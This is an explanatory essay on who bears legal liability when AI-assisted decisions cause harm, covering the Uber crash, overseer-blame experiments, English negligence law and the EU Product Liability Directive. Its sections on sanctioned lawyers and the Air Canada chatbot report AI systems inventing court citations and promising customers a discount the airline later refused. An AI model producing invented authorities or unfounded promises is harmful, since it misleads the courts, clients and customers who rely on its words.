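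The best-known case involving AI is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crossing, when an Uber test car hit her. It was the first time that a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over if necessary, which put her on the loop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019, and Chiodo and colleagues draw on it for most of these timings:

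| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down. |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg. |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The system classifies her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". |
| 1.5 | The system first predicts a conflict between her path and the car's. |
| 0.2 | The car begins a controlled slowdown and gives the operator her first warning. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel. |

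The system misclassified Herzberg because Uber hadn't programmed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. It also did little in the last second and a half before the crash. Uber had set it to hold back emergency braking for one second after it detected a hazard, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in during that time. But the system didn't warn the operator when that second began. It warned her only 0.2 seconds before the crash, which is about the minimum time a person needs to react.

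Uber expected operators to hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake for the whole journey without touching either, because touching them would switch the system off. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes before the crash, and the operator had nothing to do in that time. Bainbridge warned about this kind of monitoring in the 1980s. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB found that the company had a poor safety culture.

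The operator was also at fault. Investigators concluded that she had been watching her phone and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Only the operator was held criminally liable. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms, and no court ruled on whether the company was liable to them. Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal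 and civil liability fell on the operator and that Uber was absolved of all legal liability, but this is right only about the criminal law.

The operator was responsible for not watching the road, since she could have done so and knew that she should. But Uber designed a job that almost nobody could do well for hours, removed the second person who might have noticed, and decided how late the warning would come. She was the only one criminally convicted. The term "moral crumple zone" describes how the blame was shared better than "innocent scapegoat" does.

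In 2004 Matthias worried about blaming people for machines they couldn't control. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple. The two concerns are compatible, because if people assume that somebody near the machine must be responsible, the easiest person to find is often the one with the least control over its design.

### Experiments on blame

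Experiments suggest that the public may divide blame in much the same way. In a 2020 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary cases in which a car controlled by two drivers, one of them sometimes a machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both the human and the machine made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Both made mistakes in the Uber crash, and juries in similar cases may lean the same way, though they would hear far more evidence than the participants did.

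In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible overseers feel. They had 274 people watch ten short videos of a delivery drone running into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each video, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were.

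Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and had less influence on the result. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible people felt, and ratings of the developer didn't differ significantly between the groups. The single-option group also made better decisions than the others. This is unsurprising because the AI system always left a correct action available until the last video.

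The groups with two or four options did no better than the group with six, so the AI system's help improved results only when it left no real choice. Employers therefore face a trade-off, because removing the choice reduces crashes but also makes the overseer feel less responsible. Participants in every group could reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The bank employee whose "reject" button only returns a file to the queue is in much the same position as the single-option group.

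These ratings measure how responsible people feel, which a developer could manipulate. If having two options is enough to make people feel responsible, a developer could offer one sensible option and one useless one, and the overseer would accept blame for what was in effect the software's decision. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. They also found that participants treated the AI system as a moral agent that could share the responsibility, a view most philosophers reject. The participants were not experienced drone operators and no real drone crashed, so professionals might react differently.

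### Whether involvement makes responsibility harder to trace

If an overseer with no real choice is a poor candidate for blame, the natural remedy is to give the overseer more influence. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this has an unavoidable drawback, because the more a person shapes the process, the harder it becomes to trace the outcome to any one contribution.

Chiodo and colleagues reason from their distinction between endpoint action, where the person makes a single choice at the end, and involved interaction, where the person answers many questions from the machine. It is easy to say what the person did when there was only one choice. In involved interaction, each answer changes what the machine does next, and each question changes how the person sees the case. A bad result could come from an early answer, a later answer to a question the machine would not otherwise have asked, or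 the way the machine phrased a question. Chiodo and colleagues think that even a complete log of the exchange may not be enough to identify the cause.

Suppose the bank's software prompts an employee to answer questions about an applicant with no credit history, including whether the postcode is relevant and whether rent payments could replace the missing record. The employee answers, and the software refuses the loan. If the bank has kept the questions, the answers and the exact version of the model, an investigator can rerun the case with one answer changed. If changing the postcode answer from relevant to irrelevant produces an approval, the refusal depended on that answer.

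This works well for the last question and less well for earlier ones. A different answer to the second question might lead the software to ask a different third question, and the log wouldn't contain the employee's answer to it. The investigator can ask the employee what they would have said, but knowing how the case turned out may affect the employee's reply. Two answers may also each have been enough to cause a refusal, so that changing either one alone makes no difference. To this extent Chiodo and colleagues are right that logs can't measure how much each contribution mattered.

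But people can assign blame without that measurement. They need to know whether the employee knowingly gave a false answer, whether the software displayed the warning it should have, and whether the manager had told staff to treat certain postcodes as suspicious. Investigators can answer the first two questions from a good log, and the third from emails and interviews. Chiodo and colleagues treat predicting a process and explaining it afterwards as the same ability, but people can sometimes explain a process they could not have predicted. For example, nobody can predict a game of chess, but a player with a record of the moves can often identify the blunder.

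The comparison also makes the simpler arrangement look better than it is. When a person makes one choice at the end, it's easy to trace the decision to that person, but the responsibility may lie elsewhere. The Uber operator's part was easy to establish, but it took an investigation to find the decisions to delay the braking and cut the crew, which probably mattered as much. Chiodo and colleagues would partly agree, since they oppose making the overseer solely liable in any of their arrangements unless the overseer was malicious or seriously negligent.

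With good logs, the trade-off is weaker than claimed, although it doesn't disappear. The log's coverage matters as much as its existence. If a bank records every click but not how many files each employee had or what the screen showed, the log will contain plenty of evidence against the employee and almost none against the bank.

### The humanwashing charge

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" has become a way to avoid scrutiny. They compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. A company can reassure customers by announcing that a human is in the loop, without saying what the human sees, when they can intervene or whether their intervention changes anything.

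Wilson and colleagues object partly to the word "loop". In early work on remotely controlled robots, information travelled from the robot's sensors to a controller and instructions travelled back, so a person could be part of an actual loop. Loan software has no such loop, since it takes in data and produces a decision. People also say a colleague is "in the loop" when they keep that colleague informed, which doesn't imply that the colleague will do anything. Wilson and colleagues think this ambiguity lets companies describe someone who only receives information as though that person were in control. They accept the term for systems that learn from human feedback, but point out that this feedback trains the system and doesn't amount to oversight.

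They test the claim by asking what effect the person has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they say, the claim is probably humanwashing. They didn't measure how common humanwashing is, but they propose surveys and workplace studies of what the people in this role do, including how often these people overrule the system.

Someone who supports human oversight could accept the test and still reject the wider suspicion. Vague language about oversight doesn't show that the practice is meaningless, and the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful involvement already cover much of what Wilson and colleagues want companies to disclose. A person may also have an effect that error rates don't capture. *Society-in-the-Loop* argues for having someone who would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has a reason to prevent it. A defender could add that an applicant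 who wants a reason or a meaningful apology needs a person to give it.

The argument from consequences is the weaker of these replies. Consequences improve decisions only if they fall on someone who can make the system safer. The Uber operator risked prison and still didn't watch the road, and no threat to her could have changed the braking delay. Applied consistently, the argument supports holding managers and developers accountable at least as much as overseers. It would also let a defender answer Wilson and colleagues by naming the person who can change the system and providing a record of the times they have done so, which would be a better answer than pointing to the presence of a human.

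## Negligence by the person who relies on or overrides the AI

A patient or loan applicant who wants compensation from an overseer usually has to prove negligence. They must show that the overseer owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than was reasonable, and thereby caused a foreseeable loss.

The duty of care is clearest in medicine, where a radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient a duty with or without software. A loan applicant has a weaker claim in negligence, because English courts rarely recognise a duty to protect someone from purely financial loss outside a contract. The applicant may have a better claim under data protection law. Where there is a duty, a court still has to decide how much checking of the AI's output was reasonable and whether more checking would have prevented the harm.

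### How much checking is reasonable

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for this, in a case about a barge that broke away from its moorings and sank. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a clinic uses software to read routine scans, and a clinician's review of each result costs £4. The review prevents a £50,000 loss once in every 2,000 scans, so *P*, the amount by which it lowers the chance of harm, is 1 in 2,000. The review is therefore worth £25 a scan, and skipping it to save £4 is careless. If the software makes a harmful error once in 1,000 scans, clinicians have to catch half of those errors for the review to be worth £25.

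If the clinicians trust the software so much that their review prevents only a tenth as many losses, the review is worth £2.50 a scan, which is less than it costs. Under Hand's formula, the clinic could then drop the review without being careless. This seems perverse, because the clinic would escape a duty to review scans by having staff who review them badly.

But the clinic could also require clinicians to record their own reading before they see the software's result. The review might then cost £10 a scan and be worth £15, in which case the clinic would be careless if it kept the old arrangement or dropped the review. Telling clinicians to try harder wouldn't be enough, since effort does little against automation bias. An individual clinician usually can't change the order in which the screen shows things, so most of the fault would lie with whoever designed the process.

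In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that a deployer should count as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do. For example, a court might require judges to enter their reasoning before they see a risk score, and a hospital might train staff on cases where its diagnostic tool fails.

The clinic also has to subtract the cost of correct results that clinicians wrongly overturn. If that cost is £3 a scan and review prevents only £2.50 of losses a scan, review does more harm than good even if the clinician works for free.

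Hand's formula is hard to use when nobody knows the numbers. Htin points out that some tools detect patterns in an image that no human can see, so a clinician can't verify the result by looking harder. Htin overstates the burden in such cases by describing it as approaching infinity, which would mean that nobody is careless for not checking. A clinician can often order a different test, such as a biopsy, and the burden is then the cost and risk of that test. Htin's more persuasive worry is that when nobody can say what a reasonable person should have done, courts tend to reason backwards from the accident and conclude that somebody was careless.

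### The Taskforce's view of English law

English courts have decided very few cases about harm caused by AI. To reduce the uncertainty, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, 2026). The taskforce is backed by the government and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales.

The statement isn't binding, and the Taskforce warns that nobody should rely on it for any particular circumstances, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. They will probably take this one seriously too.

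The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that the ordinary law of negligence can deal with AI. Under that law, professionals must act as a reasonable body of their profession would. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that, under the Bolam test, a clinician isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. Under a later case, Bolitho, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis.

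If most radiologists stopped looking at scans that the software had cleared, the Bolam test alone might protect them, since their peers would be doing the same. Under Bolitho they would also need a good reason, such as evidence that the software misses so few problems that a second look adds nothing.

Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, lists the failings that the Taskforce identifies among lawyers, most of which apply to other professions too. They include using a system without properly investigating, understanding or testing it, and hiding its use from the client. A lawyer who puts confidential information into an insecure system or doesn't oversee the AI's outputs is also likely to be in breach. Poor oversight can mean sending a client a document without reviewing it or failing to consider where the system might be biased.

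The Taskforce doesn't settle how much oversight is enough. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the failure to oversee outputs as a failure to put a "human in the loop". But a professional who clicks "approve" without reading the output is in the loop, and no sensible court would treat that click as reasonable care.

Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have used it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the Taskforce's three examples:

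- A radiologist doesn't use an extremely effective system for finding cancerous tumours, which was available at a reasonable cost.
- An auditor doesn't use AI to look for fraud among so many similar transactions that people couldn't realistically review them all.
- A solicitor doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

The Taskforce reasons that AI is a tool like any other, and that the tools a profession expects its members to use change over time. A&O Shearman objects that professionals should normally be free to choose their tools, and infers from the radiologist example that liability is likely only where the choice could greatly affect the outcome. Clyde & Co sees a tension between expecting clinicians to use AI and requiring them to oversee it when the AI is more accurate than they are, because the evidence that makes it careless not to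 use the AI also makes it harder to defend overruling it.

Under the rule of contributory negligence, a court can reduce the damages of a person harmed by an AI system if their own carelessness contributed to the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports a statement that gives the example of someone who follows a driving route planned by AI, knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. The Taskforce thinks the rule will matter more in commercial disputes, such as when a business ignores the developer's warnings. The rule offers little help to a negligent radiologist, because the patient usually had no part in reading the scan.

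### Whether a proper check would have helped

Even a grossly careless overseer isn't liable if the carelessness made no difference to the outcome. Carla, the bank employee who approved a refusal without opening the file, may be an example. If the software flaw that Ben missed despite reading carefully also affected her file, she would probably have missed it even with a proper review, so her breach of any duty she owed the applicant wouldn't have caused the refusal.

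English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the breach, and the claimant has to show that it probably wouldn't have. This test produces strange results when reviewers catch only some errors. Suppose 100 patients suffer harm because clinicians approved the software's wrong results without looking, and proper reviews would have caught 40 per cent of the errors. About 40 patients would have avoided harm, but if nothing distinguishes one case from another, no patient can show that a review would probably have helped, and all 100 lose. All 100 would win if proper reviews would have caught 60 per cent of the errors.

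In real cases, some errors are easier to spot than others, so a patient whose scan showed an obvious bleed has a good claim, while one with a faint bleed may not. Still, the test is most lenient on overseers where oversight works worst. French courts can compensate a patient for losing a chance of a better outcome, so each of the 100 patients might recover 40 per cent of their loss. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declined to do this for medical injuries in 2005.

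The Taskforce suggests ways around some of these problems. If a professional should have recorded why they trusted an output but didn't, a court may treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Experts can run the system again with different inputs to see what would have changed its output. The professional's decision is harder to test this way, although a court could ask other clinicians to read the same scan.

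Where it is scientifically impossible to prove what caused the harm, a court might accept proof that the breach materially increased the risk. The House of Lords did this in the Fairchild case for workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. A&O Shearman notes that courts haven't extended this approach beyond personal injury. According to the Law Gazette, the Taskforce accepts that "liability gaps" may arise when claimants can't prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

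### The clinician's four cases

A clinician can follow or reject an AI system's advice, and the advice can turn out to be right or wrong.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician follows it** | The patient gets the right treatment and has no reason to sue. | The patient suffers harm. Was it reasonable to rely on the AI? |
| **Clinician rejects it** | The patient suffers harm. Was it reasonable to overrule the AI? | The clinician has prevented harm, and there is no claim. |

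If a clinician follows wrong advice from an AI system, whether they were negligent depends on what they knew about the system and what else was in the patient's file. A radiologist who accepts a "no bleeding" result when the scan plainly shows blood is negligent. If the system has a good record and the bleed is faint, relying on it may have been reasonable. If it was reasonable, Clyde & Co explains, the patient's claim against the clinician would fail, and the patient would have to consider suing whoever built or supplied the tool.

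Rejecting correct advice isn't negligent in itself either. The radiologist may know that the system often mistakes calcium deposits for blood, and a note saying so would help the defence. But the patient's lawyer can point out that the correct answer was on the screen and the radiologist dismissed it.

A clinician can harm a patient by following an AI system's wrong advice or by rejecting its correct advice. Nobody sues over correct decisions, so a clinician gets no legal credit for rightly overruling the system. The incentive to follow its advice therefore depends on how courts treat the two harmful mistakes.

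### What mock jurors think

American juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge imaginary cases. The results matter less for England, where judges decide such claims.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed the checks. In the scenarios, an AI system advised a doctor treating a patient with ovarian cancer to give either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient, so the AI's advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

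Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. The average ratings were:

| What the doctor did | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
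| Rejected the unusual dose and gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Rejected the standard dose and gave the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

Participants were hardest on doctors who went against both the AI and normal practice. But doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose gained little or nothing from following normal practice. In the 2020 experiment, participants judged them slightly more harshly than doctors who accepted the unusual dose. This contradicts the fear of some legal scholars that negligence law would push doctors to ignore AI whenever it departed from standard care.

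Tacconelli and colleagues regard their American results as a replication. The overall pattern is similar, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. They also tested 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors also thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice (6.03) than to reject it (5.31). All the results come from one story about one drug, and the researchers told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm.

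A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* tested radiologists' liability in more detail. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer and was being sued. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

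| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as no AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the problem, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the problem, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's defence was significantly weaker when the AI had found the brain bleed that the radiologist missed. An AI that also missed it made no significant difference. Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist, especially in the brain bleed case. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes.

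This explanation fits the false alarms better than the missed bleeds. A system that is wrong about only 1 per cent of the scans it clears sounds very reliable. Participants may have reasoned that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

If the brain bleed percentages applied to any harmful decision, a radiologist would lose 72.9 per cent of the time after rejecting correct advice and 50 per cent of the time after following wrong advice. A radiologist who cared only about avoiding an adverse verdict would then be safer following the AI whenever the chance that it was right exceeded about 41 per cent. A radiologist could therefore have a legal reason to follow the AI even when they thought it was probably wrong.

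How the radiologist works also affects the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, describes a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal but the radiologist found no bleeding, and the patient suffered brain damage after receiving a blood-thinning drug. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI, 74 of 140 did.

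The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so participants were judging the care taken. A hospital could respond by requiring two readings, which might also improve diagnoses, but the study doesn't show that it would. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, as saying that the cost of disagreeing with AI is "too high". Baird thinks patients go through unnecessary follow-up tests as a result, which everyone pays for.

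All these participants read a short summary. Real jurors would hear experts from both sides and might see the scan, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose. The differences between versions are more informative.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have been much firmer with lawyers who cite cases invented by an AI system in their filings. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), listed in Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*, two lawyers submitted at least six invented decisions from ChatGPT and stood by them when challenged. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

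Penalties have since become much heavier. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York, *Flycatcher*, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations personally, and later filed more false ones. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes another case, in which a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 in costs.

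American federal courts have long required lawyers to read the cases they rely on, and the *Flycatcher* judge said the lawyer would have broken this rule even if everything in the lawyer's explanation were true. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one American state has amended its court rules to require verification in filings that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. It also cites research finding that specialist legal research tools hallucinate 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so asking another AI system isn't a safe way to check.

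These penalties enforce a lawyer's duties to the court and aren't damages for negligence. The *Flycatcher* judge raised the issue without a request from the other side, and so had to find bad faith, which is harder to establish than carelessness. A client who loses a case this way could also sue the lawyer for negligence, but would have to show that the case had value before the lawyer mishandled it.

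According to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases from around the world by late November 2026. It mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out errors nobody noticed. It also includes errors by people who aren't lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis in which 60 per cent of the American cases involved people representing themselves.

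New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from recent months.

### Why checking is harder in diagnosis

Lawyers can reasonably be expected to check citations because public records show whether a case exists. Checking 60 cases at three minutes each takes three hours, which costs $1,200 at $400 an hour. The *Flycatcher* lawyer paid a penalty more than 30 times that amount. Under Hand's formula, even a 3 per cent chance of a penalty that size would have justified the check, without counting the client's loss.

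Other legal errors are harder to find. In the analysis that Legal Reader cites, 53 per cent of the errors were invented cases and 26 per cent were wrong descriptions of real ones. To find a wrong description, a lawyer has to read the decision and understand it.

A radiologist cannot look up whether a patient has a tumour the way a lawyer can look up a citation in a public record. Rereading the scan means relying on the same image the AI used, and the radiologist may make the same mistake. A biopsy or a later scan would give better evidence, but it costs more and may harm the patient. A court can therefore expect a lawyer to get every citation right, but can only expect a radiologist to go about the diagnosis sensibly. That might mean reading the scan before seeing the AI's result, knowing how often the AI is wrong, and ordering another test when a disagreement could be dangerous.

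A bank employee who reviews an AI's loan recommendations is somewhere in between. The employee can check an applicant's income against a payslip in a few minutes, so approving a refusal based on the wrong income is hard to excuse. But nobody can look up whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

### The signature and the power to control

Courts can punish a lawyer for a signature alone because reading the document is always within the lawyer's power. Other overseers often sign for things they couldn't have checked. In *When Humans Retain the Signature but Lose Control*, Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that fault-based liability should depend on whether the person could really control the process and whether they used that ability. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), the argument compares Spanish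 and French law and gives four conditions for effective control:

- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene

On this view it would be wrong to hold Ben liable just because his name is on the refusal, since he didn't understand the system well enough to spot its flaw. Anna noticed the contradictory payslip, so it is easy to hold her liable if her manager would have accepted the correction. It is harder if the manager routinely punished staff for overruling the software.

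Silva Urdaneta adds two limits. Poor oversight doesn't make anyone liable unless it caused the harm, though a court may be able to compensate the victim for a lost chance. If the overseer had no control, liability doesn't automatically pass to the deployer or developer. The court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered.

Carla never opened the file, so she had none of the relevant information and exercised no control. If liability requires control that someone actually exercised, she could escape it because she did nothing. Anna, who at least looked, would be worse off, and overseers would have a reason to look at as little as possible.

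A better approach is to ask whether Carla could have exercised control and, if so, treat her failure to do so as the breach. If she had ten minutes for the file and spent them on her phone, she could have exercised control and didn't. The same reasoning applies to an overseer who skips the training and then claims not to understand the system, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person in that job would have known. The judge in *Flycatcher* similarly found that the lawyer either knew the citations were unsound or consciously avoided learning that they were.

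An even clearer example is another New York case, involving a company called LiveVideo, in which a lawyer gave up control over court filings. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026), the lawyer let other people use the lawyer's court login to file papers that the lawyer hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. A judge treated this as abandoning a duty that lawyers can't delegate, and the court imposed a financial penalty on both the lawyer and the client.

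In Carla's actual situation, nobody could have checked the files properly at the pace her manager set, so her failure to look isn't good evidence of carelessness. A reasonable person in her position might still have told the manager that the checks weren't happening. If she did, and the bank kept the target, the bank controlled the pace that prevented proper checks.

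## How liability is divided between the overseer, the deployer and the developer

Botero Arcila (2023) asks who should compensate a person if an AI decision tool unfairly discriminates against them while a human resources professional is supervising it. It could be the professional, the employer that bought the tool, or the developer. The overseer is rarely worth suing, because one who took reasonable care isn't negligent and one who didn't probably can't pay a large sum. Most people will therefore seek compensation from the deployer or the developer.

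### The deployer

Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that their staff commit at work, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects extending this rule to AI systems in English law. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an AI system isn't a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer is still liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI.

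Suppose a hospital radiologist approves a wrong "no bleeding" result from scan-reading software. If the approval was negligent, the hospital is vicariously liable. If the radiologist had good reason to trust the software, or the hospital had removed the radiologist, no member of staff has been negligent. The patient then can't rely on vicarious liability and would have to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example in choosing or testing the software.

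Some duties fill part of this gap because their holders can't legally pass them on. Mandagere's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty to the patients it treats, and the duty of people whose work on a road endangers its users. An NHS trust, which runs public hospitals in England, can't escape liability for a defective diagnostic tool by arguing that the developer was at fault. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks the holder of such a duty is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI.

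Liability is less clear when nobody was careless. English courts have usually treated a non-delegable duty as a duty to make sure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. If a hospital sends its scans to an outside clinic and a radiologist there is careless, the hospital is liable. If well-made and well-tested software misses a bleed, the patient could argue that the court should judge the software's reading as it would judge a radiologist's. The hospital could reply that software can't be careless. The Taskforce's example involves a defective tool, so it doesn't settle this.

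A trust that pays the patient can try to recover the money from the developer under a promise in the purchase contract. Mills & Reeve notes that the trust can also try to do so under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one wrongdoer claim a share from another.

Companies are also responsible for what their AI systems tell the public. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The court held the airline just as responsible for the chatbot's words as for the rest of its website. It didn't need to treat the chatbot as an employee, because the airline had chosen to use the chatbot to communicate with its customers.

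### The developer under the EU's new directive

A patient usually has no contract with the developer of the software. In a negligence claim, the patient would have to show what the developer did wrong in building a model that even its engineers may not fully understand. Product liability is strict, so the patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless.

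The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, extends product liability to AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on the market or into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which lawmakers wrote with physical goods in mind.

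Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the hospital's own computers or on the developer's servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so developers can't use a system's ability to learn as an excuse. If Matthias's adaptive lifts injured someone, their maker couldn't use as a defence the fact that the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory.

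The articles of the European Union's directive also make defects easier to prove. A claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, though the court must limit this to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
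- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut these presumptions.

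The presumption about safety rules could make developers liable for poor oversight design. If a developer sells a diagnostic system whose results no radiologist can interpret, and a patient suffers harm that proper oversight would have prevented, the patient could argue that the breach of Article 14 of the AI Act is enough for the court to presume a defect. For medical devices, patients cannot make this argument until the high-risk duties start to apply in August 2028.

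Under the directive, people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. They can't claim for pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination by themselves. The directive therefore helps the patient with the missed bleed but not the loan applicant or the job applicant, who still have to rely mainly on data protection, discrimination and consumer law.

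### Whether the overseer's failure helps the developer

Under the directive, a court can't reduce the developer's liability to a patient because somebody else's act or omission contributed to the damage, such as a radiologist's failure to spot the software's mistake. The developer has to compensate the patient in full and then use national law to claim a share from the hospital or the radiologist. The court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault. If an inattentive driver and a defective driving system together cause a crash, the court may reduce the driver's compensation but not an injured pedestrian's.

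The developer can still argue that the product wasn't defective, because an error rate that would be alarming in software that works alone may be acceptably safe in software sold to specialists as a second opinion. But under the directive's preamble, warnings can't make a defective product safe, and a machine user's lack of concentration counts as foreseeable behaviour. It seems just as foreseeable that a radiologist will look less carefully after a thousand correct results.

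English law gives the patient less help, because strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods and the Taskforce thinks software alone is unlikely to count. Clyde & Co suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might be a product while a chatbot that a clinician consults might not be, although both could give the same wrong answer. If the radiologist, the hospital and the developer all took reasonable care, a patient harmed by software alone may have no claim, except perhaps under the hospital's non-delegable duty.

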